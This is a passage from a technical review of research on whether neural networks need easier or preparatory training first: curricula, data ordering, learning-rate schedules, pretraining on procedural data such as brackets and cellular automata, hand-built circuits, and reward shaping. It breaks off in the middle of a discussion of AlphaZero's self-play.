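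The result also shows that a network need not learn a task's logical components first. Carrying makes the higher digits depend on the lower ones, but the intervention suggests that learning the lower digits depends on learning the higher ones. A test based on components being learned first would count this order as an inversion and therefore as evidence against dependence. The order in which skills emerge can thus suggest a dependence where there is none or hide one that exists.

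Interventions can also show that a supposed prerequisite is unnecessary. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tests the common assumption that training on computer code helps language models reason. Researchers trained models on controlled amounts of standalone code, code mixed with ordinary language, mathematics and general text. Standalone code improved programming but did not by itself improve difficult mathematical reasoning. When the training budget was fixed, code could even compete with mathematics, much as common tasks competed with rare ones in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

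## Experiments that change the order of training data

Zhao and colleagues blocked a skill by corrupting part of the training data. A milder intervention leaves the data intact and changes only its order. If networks build hard skills from easier ones, showing them the easier material first should help. In most experiments on image classifiers and language models, the benefit has been small, temporary or absent.

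### The dispute over starting small

In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Some sentences were simple, such as "boys chase dogs". Others contained relative clauses, such as "boys who chase the dog see girls", where the network had to remember "boys" across the clause to predict "see" rather than "sees". The network failed when it trained on the full mixture, but succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

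The network also succeeded on the full mixture when Elman limited its memory. He erased its record of earlier words every few words at first, and less often later. A network with a short memory can learn only from short stretches of text, so the limit had much the same effect as training on simple sentences. Elman called his finding "the importance of starting small".

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. Their recurrent networks learned similar languages from the full mixture, without staging. When the researchers made the languages more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences made the results worse. Such restrictions give the network clues that link words across a clause. For example, if dogs bark and boys don't, "barks" in "the dog that the boys see barks" must go with "dog". Rohde and Plaut suggested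 that Elman's network may have failed because its starting weights were too close to zero.

As with the pentominoes, a network's failure without help had looked like evidence for the necessity claim until other researchers changed the training set-up.

### Easy first, hard first and random order

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test the effect of training order. They scored each image's difficulty by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. A classifier then started with part of the dataset and received the rest on a schedule. The images arrived easiest first, hardest first or in random order.

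The random order is an important control because a network that starts with a fifth of the images sees those images more often than the others, whatever their difficulty. If the random order works as well as the easy-first order, the benefit comes from the growing dataset.

Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules for each order. The best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average run by luck alone, so they also made 180 comparisons with ordinary training and took the best. Against this stricter baseline, no order gave a statistically significant benefit on two standard datasets when training lasted about 100 passes through the data. Training on hard images first made the networks learn difficult images earlier, but their final accuracy was about the same.

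Easy-first order helped in two situations, one of which was very short training, equivalent to one or five passes through the data. The benefit was larger for the shorter run, which supports the speed claim. In the shortest runs, the random order also beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from seeing fewer images more often.

The other situation was training on wrong labels. When Wu and colleagues scrambled the labels of 20% to 80% of the images, easy-first order did much better than the other orders. Mislabelled images look difficult, so this order puts them last. With 20% or 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images, so the networks gained from having bad labels filtered out rather than from the order of the examples.

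Language models usually train on noisy text and see most of it only once, so they resemble both of these cases. An effect of order is therefore more likely to appear in language models than in image classifiers with clean labels and plenty of training time.

### Ordered pretraining of language models

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 language models on web text. Most had 500 million parameters and saw 10 billion tokens. The researchers sorted documents by six measures of difficulty:

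- how far a document can be compressed
- the variety of its vocabulary
- its readability
- its length
- the number of tokens per word
- how hard another language model found it to predict

When the training data was sorted strictly from easy to hard, five of the six difficulty measures produced models that outperformed a shuffled baseline for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary variety gave the best result, a peak score 1.8% above the baseline's with 17.9% fewer steps. Across all their methods, Zhang and colleagues report needing 18–45% fewer steps to match the baseline, although the figures near 45% are for models that reached only 99.5% of its score.

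Using the ordered text as a warm-up produced a more lasting gain. After the first 10 billion tokens, both the ordered model and the baseline trained on another 10 billion tokens in random order. The model that had started with text sorted by vocabulary finished 2.6% ahead of the baseline, or 3.5% ahead when restarted from its best checkpoint instead of its last. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the advantage was about 3.1%. These results are the best evidence here that order can do more than speed up early training.

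Some of the gain, however, came from leaving documents out. A model restarted from its best checkpoint has skipped the documents at the end of the ordering, which may be noisy as well as difficult. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues took only the documents that a model had seen before its best checkpoint, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. The new model beat the ordinary baseline but did worse than the model trained on the same documents in order, so the order explains the rest of the gain.

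None of the six measures is close to difficulty in the sense of component and composite tasks. The readability score is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Sorting training text by readability does not necessarily put subtraction before long division. The sentence "Every even number above two is the sum of two primes" has 11 words and about 15 syllables, so it scores around 80, which counts as easy reading, but it states Goldbach's conjecture, a famously hard problem in number theory.

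Much of the other evidence comes from BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person hears while learning a language. In the first round, 13 teams (41.9%) tried some form of curriculum, but *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. Curricula were again the most popular approach in the second round, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) found that the most effective entries changed the architecture, the training objective or the training procedure. Contest entries differ in many ways, so these results are only a rough guide to the effect of order.

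Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, ran a more controlled comparison on BabyLM text. They suspected that earlier curricula had failed because what is difficult for people differs from what is difficult for networks. So they first trained a model on shuffled text and scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient. Documents with high scores are typical, so training on them also helps with other documents, while those with low scores are outliers. They then trained new models on documents sorted by this score.

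One of the best curricula that Schoenegger and colleagues tested raised the average accuracy of a 126-million-parameter RoBERTa model from 51.2% to 59.2%. The best result for a 97-million-parameter Llama model was 58.4%, compared with 54.1% for random order. The RoBERTa curriculum arranged documents in ascending order of influence and the Llama curriculum in descending order, and neither direction was reliably better. If both directions can beat shuffling, moving from easy to hard is unlikely to be the cause of the gains. The researchers also trained only one model of each type for each combination of dataset and curriculum, so some differences may be due to chance.

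*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares easy-first and hard-first fine-tuning on mathematics and finds that the better order depends on the model and the task.

### A staged course in reasoning

In *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?*, Fu (2025) tested staged training directly on reasoning problems. Fu divided about 16,400 questions into four levels, from one-step arithmetic to problems that combine several facts, and trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, called Cognivolve, on each level in turn. The baseline model trained on all the questions together.

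| Result | Staged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Updates needed to reach 30% correct answers | 500 | 1,000 |
| Final rate of correct answers | 21% | 32% |
| Final match with the reference reasoning steps | 90% | 88% |

Fu presents the result as evidence that staged training improves sample efficiency and makes the model's reasoning more transparent. The speed advantage is the smallest the experiment could have detected, because Fu logged results only every 500 updates. The staged model ended up with about a third fewer correct answers. It had passed 30% early on, so it seems to have lost ability in the later stages.

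Fu also reports nearly eight times as many attention heads specialised for reasoning in the staged model. (Attention heads are the units a transformer uses to pick out relevant tokens.) But the reported average is 6,814 heads, and a GPT-2 of this size has only 144. The count must therefore include the same heads many times, and Fu advises reading it only as a relative trend.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order either. Fu says the two runs had equal numbers of steps, but in the results the staged run ends after roughly 10,000 steps and the baseline continues to 60,000. The learning rates also differed. The staged model might have caught up with more training on mixed questions, as Fu suggests, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer staging for accuracy.

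### How the learning rate can hide or create an effect

The learning rate is the step size η in the gradient descent formula. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, because smaller steps reduce the effect of random variation between batches. As a result, data at the end of training moves the parameters less than data at the beginning.

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first tenth of the data accounts for 19% of the total step size and the last tenth for 1%. Shuffling spreads easy and hard examples evenly across the large and small steps, but an easy-to-hard order gives the hardest examples the smallest steps, which may cancel any benefit of training on easier examples first.

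In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of text, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, sorted text gave a much lower loss than shuffled text on held-out, high-quality documents. The advantage shrank as they made the learning rate fall further or for longer, and eventually became negligible.

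They kept the learning rate high and averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints to get the smoothing that small steps would otherwise provide. The table gives average scores across eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training (cosine schedule) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

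Sorting made the most difference when the learning rate was constant. But in the fairest comparison, the best sorted model beat the best shuffled one by only 0.39 points. The pattern is also less clear than for the loss, since sorting still helped a little under the cosine schedule. Luo and colleagues report a gain of 1.64% over standard training on shuffled text when they combined sorting with checkpoint averaging and a milder fall in the learning rate.

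The learning-rate schedule can reverse which order of training data works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes over 250 runs in which models trained first on general web text and then on a mixture that included mathematical text. Each comparison used a fixed amount of mathematics and varied only when it appeared. If the learning rate fell throughout the second phase, spreading the mathematics out gave a lower final loss on mathematical text than saving it for the end. Saving it for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The best schedules kept the rate high for some time after the mathematics first appeared and lowered it only near the end of training.

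Smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that adding extra curated data in the last tenth of training improved the model when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but made it slightly worse under a cosine schedule. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) shows that the best place for high-quality data depends on both the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's settings, and may be well before the end of training.

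These four studies concern the quality or subject matter of the data rather than its difficulty, but the mechanism should apply to any sorted data. This mechanism makes many null results on curricula hard to interpret, because researchers often took their learning-rate schedule from work on shuffled data. Zhang and colleagues used a constant learning rate, which may be one reason they found a benefit. In Fu's experiment, the peak learning rate for the hardest questions was a fifth of that for the easiest.

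An apparent benefit can also come from the text a model was trained on last. Luo and colleagues tested their models on high-quality text, so the sorted run ended with the documents most like the test. When they reversed the order, the loss rose during training as the documents became less like the test text. A model may score well because it was recently trained on similar text, even if the earlier documents did nothing to help it learn from the later ones.

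### Reordering data and removing it

Experiments that change only the order of training data can't show whether a model needs easy material, because the shuffled dataset contains the same easy material as the sorted one. If a network performs equally well when trained on either, it may not have needed a curriculum, or it may have followed an implicit one in the shuffled data.

Each comparison answers a different question:

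| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Easy-first or shuffled, with the same examples | Whether the order matters |
| Shuffled, with or without the easy examples | Whether the easy examples matter |
| Easy-first or hard-first, with the same examples | Whether the direction matters |

In the second comparison, the researcher has to replace the easy examples with other data, or the model trained without them will also have less data. The comparison is difficult to run on ordinary text because hard documents contain easy material too. A university textbook includes short sums and plain sentences, so a model could still learn the skills that children's books teach even if every children's book were removed.

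Kalyan, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, came close to making both comparisons. They generated text for five stages of childhood, up to age ten, and trained a 135-million-parameter model in three ways. On questions from the last stage, the model scored 9.82 after training on that stage alone, 9.79 after training on all the stages mixed, and 10.44 after training on the stages in order.

Removing the easier stages did no harm compared with mixing them in. The ordered model did best, but perhaps partly because its training had just ended with last-stage text. On questions from the first stage, it scored 11.56, well below the mixed model's 12.73. The ordered model also had more text to learn from than the model trained only on the last stage, since all five stages contain 23.4 billion tokens and the last contains 6.8 billion. To find out whether the easier text helped because it was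 easier, Kalyan and colleagues would have to compare it with the same amount of additional last-stage text.

On the 16-bit parity task, Michaud and colleagues' networks needed the component tasks in their training data but did not need to see them first.

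## Training first on data without meaning

Easy material is hard to separate from ordinary text, but researchers can generate the first training data with a short program. This procedural data might be nested brackets or sorted lists of numbers. It contains no words or facts about the world, so if it helps a model learn language, it cannot do so by teaching the model such knowledge. Training on it is therefore the closest available test of whether material that is useless in itself can prepare a model for something else.

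### Ten kinds of abstract data

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on one kind of procedural data at a time and then on another task or on ordinary data. The arrows below separate the model's input from the output it had to produce.

| Data | Rule | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | Close the most recent open bracket first | ( [ { } ] ) |
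| Crossing brackets | Close every bracket, in any order | ( [ { ] ) } |
| Identity | Copy the list | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Reverse | Copy the list backwards | 1 2 3 → 3 2 1 |
| Sort | Put the list in order | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 |
| Set | Remove repeats | 1 2 2 → 1 2 |
| Union | Merge two lists and remove repeats | 1 2 and 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Delete | Remove a named item | 1 2 3, without 2 → 1 3 |
| Stack | Pile up items, take off the top one at each P, and list the rest from the top | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 |
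| Cellular automaton | Update each cell in a row from its own value and its two neighbours | 00010110 → 00111110 |

The first experiments used tiny transformers, most with only two layers, to find out which skills each kind of data improved. In a retrieval test, the model read 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then had to give the value for one of the markers. Models trained only on this task averaged 11% accuracy after 10,000 steps, while models first trained on nested brackets averaged 98%.

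To close nested brackets correctly, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. With crossing brackets, it only needs to count how many of each type are open. This may be why training on crossing brackets did little to improve retrieval, where average accuracy was between 7% and 19%.

No kind of data helped with every task. Training first on cellular automaton data raised accuracy on adding numbers written backwards from 76% to 91%, although results varied widely between runs. Training first on reversing lists cut accuracy on sorting from 83% to 17%.

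### Adding data and replacing it

Jiang and colleagues then moved to larger models and ordinary data, using two designs. In the additive design, every model received the same amount of ordinary data, and some received procedural data first. This tests whether procedural data contributes something that ordinary data does not. In the substitutive design, the researchers gave the model trained first on procedural data less and less ordinary data, until it only just matched the model trained without procedural data. This measures how much ordinary data the procedural data can replace.

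In the additive design, two to four million procedural tokens clearly improved models with about 124 million parameters. Two million tokens equaled 0.1% to 0.3% of the ordinary data that followed. The table shows the savings in the substitutive design.

| Ordinary data | Full amount (tokens) | Share needed after preparation | Procedural tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 55% | 2.1 million |
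| Computer code | 1 billion | 67% | 2.1 million |
| Mathematics questions | 1.6 billion | 86% | 10.4 million |

Each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of web text. The savings were smaller for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 82 million procedural tokens, it needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code it would otherwise have needed, so each procedural token replaced about 26 tokens of web text.

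These figures measure how quickly the models learned, since the unprepared model reached the same loss with more data. The preparation had a modest effect on what the finished models could do. For example, accuracy on a set of school science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%.

### What the controls rule out

Procedural training might help for reasons unrelated to brackets or sorting. For example, training on any data changes the magnitudes of a network's parameters, and a network with better-scaled parameters may learn faster. Jiang and colleagues tested several such explanations.

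In the first control, shuffling the tokens within each procedural sequence kept the same tokens but destroyed the rule. Retrieval accuracy fell to 10%, about the same as with no preparation. The benefit therefore did not come from the extra training steps or the mix of tokens.

Next they trained models on intact sequences and shuffled the parameters within each layer, which preserved the parameters' sizes but not their arrangement. For each task, the table uses the preparation that had worked best.

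| Task | No preparation | Prepared | Prepared, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11% | 99% | 17% |
| Addition | 59% | 88% | 61% |
| Addition with reversed digits | 76% | 90% | 83% |
| Sorting | 83% | 99% | 94% |

The control rules out parameter size as the main explanation for retrieval and addition, but not for sorting, where about 70% of the gain remained. The results for reversed addition varied too much between runs to support either conclusion.

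A third possibility was that preparation merely sharpened the model's attention, so that each attention head concentrated on fewer tokens. The researchers measured this with entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of attention that a head gives to each token. A head that divides its attention equally between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.7, and one that spreads it over twenty has an entropy of about 3. After preparation on the stack task and training on retrieval, five of a model's eight heads had an entropy near 0.8. The three sharpest heads carried the whole benefit when the researchers transferred them alone. But forcing three heads in an unprepared model to be equally sharp worked much less well. The heads had to attend to the right tokens, and sharpness alone did not achieve that.

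Finally, the researchers kept some of the prepared layers and reset the rest to random values. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Models prepared by copying lists scored 19% on retrieval when they kept all their prepared layers, but 99% when they kept only the attention layers. Part of the prepared network was therefore hurting retrieval, which rules out the idea that the whole network is simply a better starting point.

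For web text, the feed-forward layers were the more useful part. Keeping only these layers reduced the share of text needed from 55% to 42%. Jiang and colleagues do not know why. Researchers usually associate these layers with stored facts, but procedural data contains none.

The first three controls used small models and artificial tasks, so they don't establish why preparation helped with web text. In the web-text runs, the learning rate started at its full value, without the gradual rise that developers often use. Early training may therefore have gone unusually badly for the unprepared models, which would exaggerate the benefit of preparation.

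### Brackets, automata and nonsense words

Earlier work on brackets includes some of the missing controls for web text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets and then on web text. This model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on web text reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer.

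In smaller models, Hu and colleagues found that training first on random strings made later learning worse, and that training first on copying sequences did not help. They also generated imitations of the bracket data that matched the frequencies of its single tokens, pairs or triples but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. The closer imitations worked better, but none worked as well as the real brackets. A first stage of extra web text was also less useful than brackets. The benefit of bracket training shrank, and could turn into harm, if the first stage lasted too long.

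The researchers then checked whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. After bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. Once the model had trained on English, keeping only those heads preserved its performance better than keeping a random half.

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used cellular automata to vary the complexity of the first training stage. They trained a separate model on each of many automaton rules, froze everything except the input and output layers, and trained those layers on visual puzzles or chess moves. Freezing the rest makes the test strict, because the model can only reuse computations it already has.

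Models trained on uniform or repetitive automata generally did worst. Those trained on complex automata that still had some order did best, while some chaotic automata were poor preparation. On the puzzles, nearly every model eventually approached perfect accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly each one reached 80%. Only the chess results show a difference in final accuracy.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave each training sequence its own rule, produced by a small random neural network. The model had to infer the rule from the sequence before it could predict what came next. After 164 million tokens of this data, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned web text, code and mathematics up to 1.6 times faster. Final perplexity was typically 4% to 6% lower. (A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain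 about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones.)

Training first on automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, nearly ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model starting on text first learns shallow local patterns, while automata require it to infer a rule from the beginning. Fairly simple automata helped most when the later data was code, and more complex ones helped most when it was web text.

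In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained models on documents made of randomly chosen three-letter nonsense words, such as "aaa" and "baa". The only structure was in the exercises, which included copying the first sentence or every sentence that contained a keyword. The researchers then trained the models to summarise real documents. The scores below measure how many words a model's summaries share with reference summaries.

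| Material to summarise | No preparation | Nonsense exercises | Pretraining on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, longer summaries | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Basketball statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| News, short summaries | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |

The nonsense exercises gave an average of 95% of the usual benefit on the first two datasets, but only 37% on the other two. Copying explains much of the gain for news. When Krishna and colleagues changed two other exercises so that the model no longer had to copy anything, the benefit almost disappeared.

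One result does not fit the view that preparatory training needs structure. In one exercise, the correct output had no connection with the input. Training on this exercise first did nothing for the longer news summaries but raised the score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7. Basketball reports are long, so perhaps the model mainly had to learn to keep producing text, though the experiment doesn't test this.

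### How long the benefit lasts

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the head start disappears once a model has seen enough ordinary data. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary data. At 3 billion parameters, training first on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, and training first on neural cellular automata raised it by 1.2. The same amount of extra ordinary text raised it by only 0.2.

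The gain from training first on brackets lasted to the end of the longest runs. In one of them, the model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Models with 7 billion parameters gained less, 0.6 points on average.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training a model to remove repeats from lists lowered its average score by 7.2 points, although this was one of the most useful exercises in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model can do this exercise by keeping a record of the tokens it has seen, without finding any particular earlier position. But they also used about a billion tokens of it, compared with a few million in the earlier work. Jiang and colleagues had found that the exercise helped most when training stopped before the model fully mastered it, so too much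 practice may explain the harm.

The two bracket studies disagree about what the model gains. Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit to a bias towards the nested structure of grammar, and their models did better on a test of grammatical sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no reliable improvement on the same test, but their models trained on brackets first were better at recalling a list of words from earlier in a text, in all 12 combinations of model size and data. They conclude that brackets teach long-range retrieval. This is plausible for nested brackets, but less plausible for the crossing brackets they mostly used, because a model can close those by counting.

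The results can also depend on chance. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiments in six languages with three random seeds for each set-up. Their smallest English models improved with every seed in seven of eight set-ups. In the other five languages, only 13 of 40 set-ups improved with every seed, and six got worse with every seed. In the remaining 21, brackets helped with some seeds and harmed with others. Most of the larger experiments used a single run, including the one in which a billion-parameter model needed 33% less data.

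Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, found that the benefit can almost disappear with further training. They trained models on English or crossing brackets, reset every parameter tied to particular tokens, and trained them on new English text. After 10 million words of the new text, the best English preparation had reduced perplexity by 45% and the best bracket preparation by 11%. After 300 million words, the order had reversed, with an advantage of about 1% from English and 3% from brackets.

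Fittschen and colleagues also cite work by Alexander Stern and colleagues, who found that training on abstract data did no better than using the same amount of computing to train on ordinary text. In the automaton experiments, however, abstract data gave an advantage that lasted through 98 billion tokens. The results may differ partly because of how well each team set up the models that weren't first trained on abstract data, since Stern and colleagues found that the gain from abstract data depended on the starting parameters.

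### Building the preparation by hand

If training on data without meaning gives a network a specific mechanism, a designer might be able to install it directly. Fittschen and colleagues did this with an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. After reading "a b c a b", it predicts "c". One attention head passes each token's identity to the next position. A later head looks for an earlier position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token there.

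The researchers first transplanted this circuit from a model trained on English into a network with random parameters. The transplant included the whole first layer and made up about 8% of the model. After 30 million words of training, the transplant had provided 79% of the benefit of the full preparation. When the researchers replaced the circuit's later heads with the same number of randomly chosen ones, the transplant provided 37%.

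They then wrote the circuit into a random network by hand, without copying any trained parameters.

| Starting point | Perplexity after 30 million words |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 88.4 |
| Full English preparation | 70.9 |
| Hand-built circuit | 70.5 |

The hand-built circuit contained no knowledge of English, yet it matched the full first stage of training. The new network skipped that stage, but its designers still needed a trained model, because they based the circuit's layout and proportions on measurements from one. The circuit also doesn't explain why the advantage from training on brackets lasted longer, because the bracket-trained model had formed no induction heads in its first stage.

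Other researchers have used simpler formulas. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) describes a regularity in trained image transformers. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that determine where a head looks, and W_V and W_proj are those that determine what it passes on, then roughly

W_Q W_Kᵀ ∝ I + ε

W_V W_proj ∝ ε − I,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and ε is noise. Starting an untrained network with these patterns improved image classification by up to 5% on a small dataset and up to 4% on a large one. Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, argue that designers can to some extent separate this benefit of a good starting point from the other effects of pretraining.

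*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) applies the idea to Mamba, a type of language model that replaces attention with a running memory. With hand-set starting values and no pretraining, Mamba learned to copy and recall 50-character strings about as well as a pretrained Mamba. Its earlier difficulty with copying seems to have come from how it was trained rather than from a limit on what the network could represent.

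Sometimes even the arrangement of the parameters matters little. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) reports that, on two tasks, copying only the average and spread of each set of trained parameters gave over 70% of the benefit of synthetic pretraining. This seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment, where retrieval collapsed, but one of the two tasks was news summarisation, where standard transformers do poorly without pretraining. Krishna and colleagues found that a network with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 on the longer news summaries without pretraining, compared with 9.9 for a standard transformer. Pretraining the copying network on nonsense exercises added almost nothing to its score.

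Simple statistics are not always enough, however. Lee and colleagues found that training on their automata worked better than a starting point of this kind.

### Useless data and useful skills

This evidence comes close to supporting the junk claim, because a model of brackets is useless to anyone who wants a model of English. But the network also learns parts that it can reuse, such as a way to find an earlier token. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues traced from brackets to English were working components of the finished model. The bracket symbols and the rule for closing them were discarded. They were also replaceable, since automata also worked and a hand-built circuit could provide a similar head start.

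There is less support for the claim that preparation is necessary. The best evidence for it is the jump in retrieval from 11% to 98%, but Jiang and colleagues stopped training the unprepared models after 10,000 steps. Several other exercises also worked just as well when the researchers kept only the attention layers. Ordinary text can also teach a closely related skill. Fittschen and colleagues' unprepared models formed induction circuits after roughly 15 to 30 million words, which is why the advantage of English preparation faded.

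A model does not seem to need facts about the world for this kind of preparation. If low-quality web text helps mainly by providing simple patterns to copy and match, a short program could provide those patterns in far fewer tokens. These experiments do not show how much of that text a program could replace, because every language model in them later trained on a large amount of ordinary data.

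## Learning from reward alone

Even meaningless exercises, such as sorting numbers, show a model the correct output. By contrast, reinforcement learning only rewards successful attempts, often without indicating which steps were right. A model that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from, so earlier training could matter a great deal.

### When success is too rare

In a simple example of the sparse-reward problem, a task takes ten steps and a beginner has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The beginner would get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success would take nearly four months on average.

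Rewarding each step separately reduces the number of attempts needed. If the learner repeats every step that has earned a reward, each new step takes about ten attempts and the whole task takes about 100. Even a single extra reward at the halfway point would reduce the total to about 200,000 attempts.

Skills the learner already has can also solve the problem. The table shows how often a learner completes all ten steps if it starts with a higher chance of completing each one.

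| Chance of getting each step right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 billion |
| 30% | 169,000 |
| 50% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 9 |
| 90% | 3 |

### Rewards for simpler functions

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, compared the two kinds of reward in populations of small computer programs. The programs copied themselves with random errors and competed for the energy they needed to run. A program gained extra energy by performing certain logical operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest operation, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. Programs had to build every operation from NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs. Performing EQU multiplied a program's energy supply by 32, while the simplest operations only doubled it.

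| Operations that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler operations | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, one for each way of withholding energy for one or two of the simpler operations. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single operation or pair was essential. But when none of the simpler operations earned energy, EQU never evolved. This supports a weak form of the necessity claim, in which a learner needs some intermediate steps but can replace any particular one.

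Lenski and colleagues also examined how one population evolved EQU. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and EQU depended on 35 of them. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler operations. One mutation earlier, the program's parent had lost the ability to perform NAND as a separate operation, which more than halved its fitness. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the EQU-performing program, EQU disappeared. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler operation.

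The lost operations look like the discarded steps of the junk claim, but much of the machinery behind them survived as part of EQU. Every simpler operation used NAND, as EQU does, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding something unrelated would have helped. The counts are also weak evidence about neural networks trained by gradient descent, because evolution searches by random mutation.

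### Shaping in animals and networks

Animal trainers use shaping, which rewards parts of a complex behaviour before the whole. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) analyses a simple mathematical model of it. In the model, a learner makes a series of yes-or-no choices and updates its parameters only if all of them are right. With 12 choices, guessing succeeds on average once in 4,096 attempts.

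In the composite task, each choice depends on a weighted sum of several component signals. The learner has to find out how to read each signal and how much weight to give it. Lee and colleagues compared direct training on this task with training on each component first. For two components, and leaving out constants, the training times are roughly

components first: 2 × 2^(T−2) + P^(2−T)

direct: 2^(T−2) / (a₁² + a₂²).

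Here P is the chance that the prepared learner gets a single choice right when it starts the composite task. Each a is the product of the learner's initial weight on a component and the correct weight, so small values mean a poor starting point. If T is 12 and both values of a are 0.125, P is about 0.58. The formulas then give about 2,300 with preparation and 33,000 without, a ratio of 14.

In this model, each component task also requires T correct choices in a row, so once T is large, training time roughly doubles with each additional choice, with or without preparation. This supports only the claim that preparation speeds up learning. The evidence that preparation is necessary is stronger when the updates are noisy. At some noise levels, direct training failed but the prepared learner succeeded, because the prepared learner did not have to learn the components and their weights at the same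 time.

The analysis also shows how one skill can help a learner acquire another that has nothing in common with it. During direct training, the learner mastered the second component faster if it was already good at the first, because doing the first part well made complete successes more frequent. Each success gave the learner information about the second part. However, both skills were components of the same task. The model also assumes that the components are independent and gives each one its own network, so the learner never has to discover how the task divides into parts.

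Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2025) studied a more realistic task in *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks*. Rats learned how much water was on offer and decided how long to wait for it before giving up. The offers came from hidden periods of plenty or scarcity, so to decide well, a rat had to infer the current period from recent offers. They trained recurrent networks on simple tasks that exercised the necessary computations, then on the rats' task. This "kindergarten curriculum learning" made training more effective. It also led networks to infer the hidden periods as the rats did, which conventional pretraining did not do. Preparation may therefore affect which solution a network finds, as well as how quickly it finds one.

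### AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, looks like a counterexample. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go after starting from random play, with no human games to learn from. Nobody first trained it on simpler games or on separate skills.

Its curriculum came from its opponents, which were copies of itself. Under the Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, a player who is d points weaker than the opponent can expect an average score of

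1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

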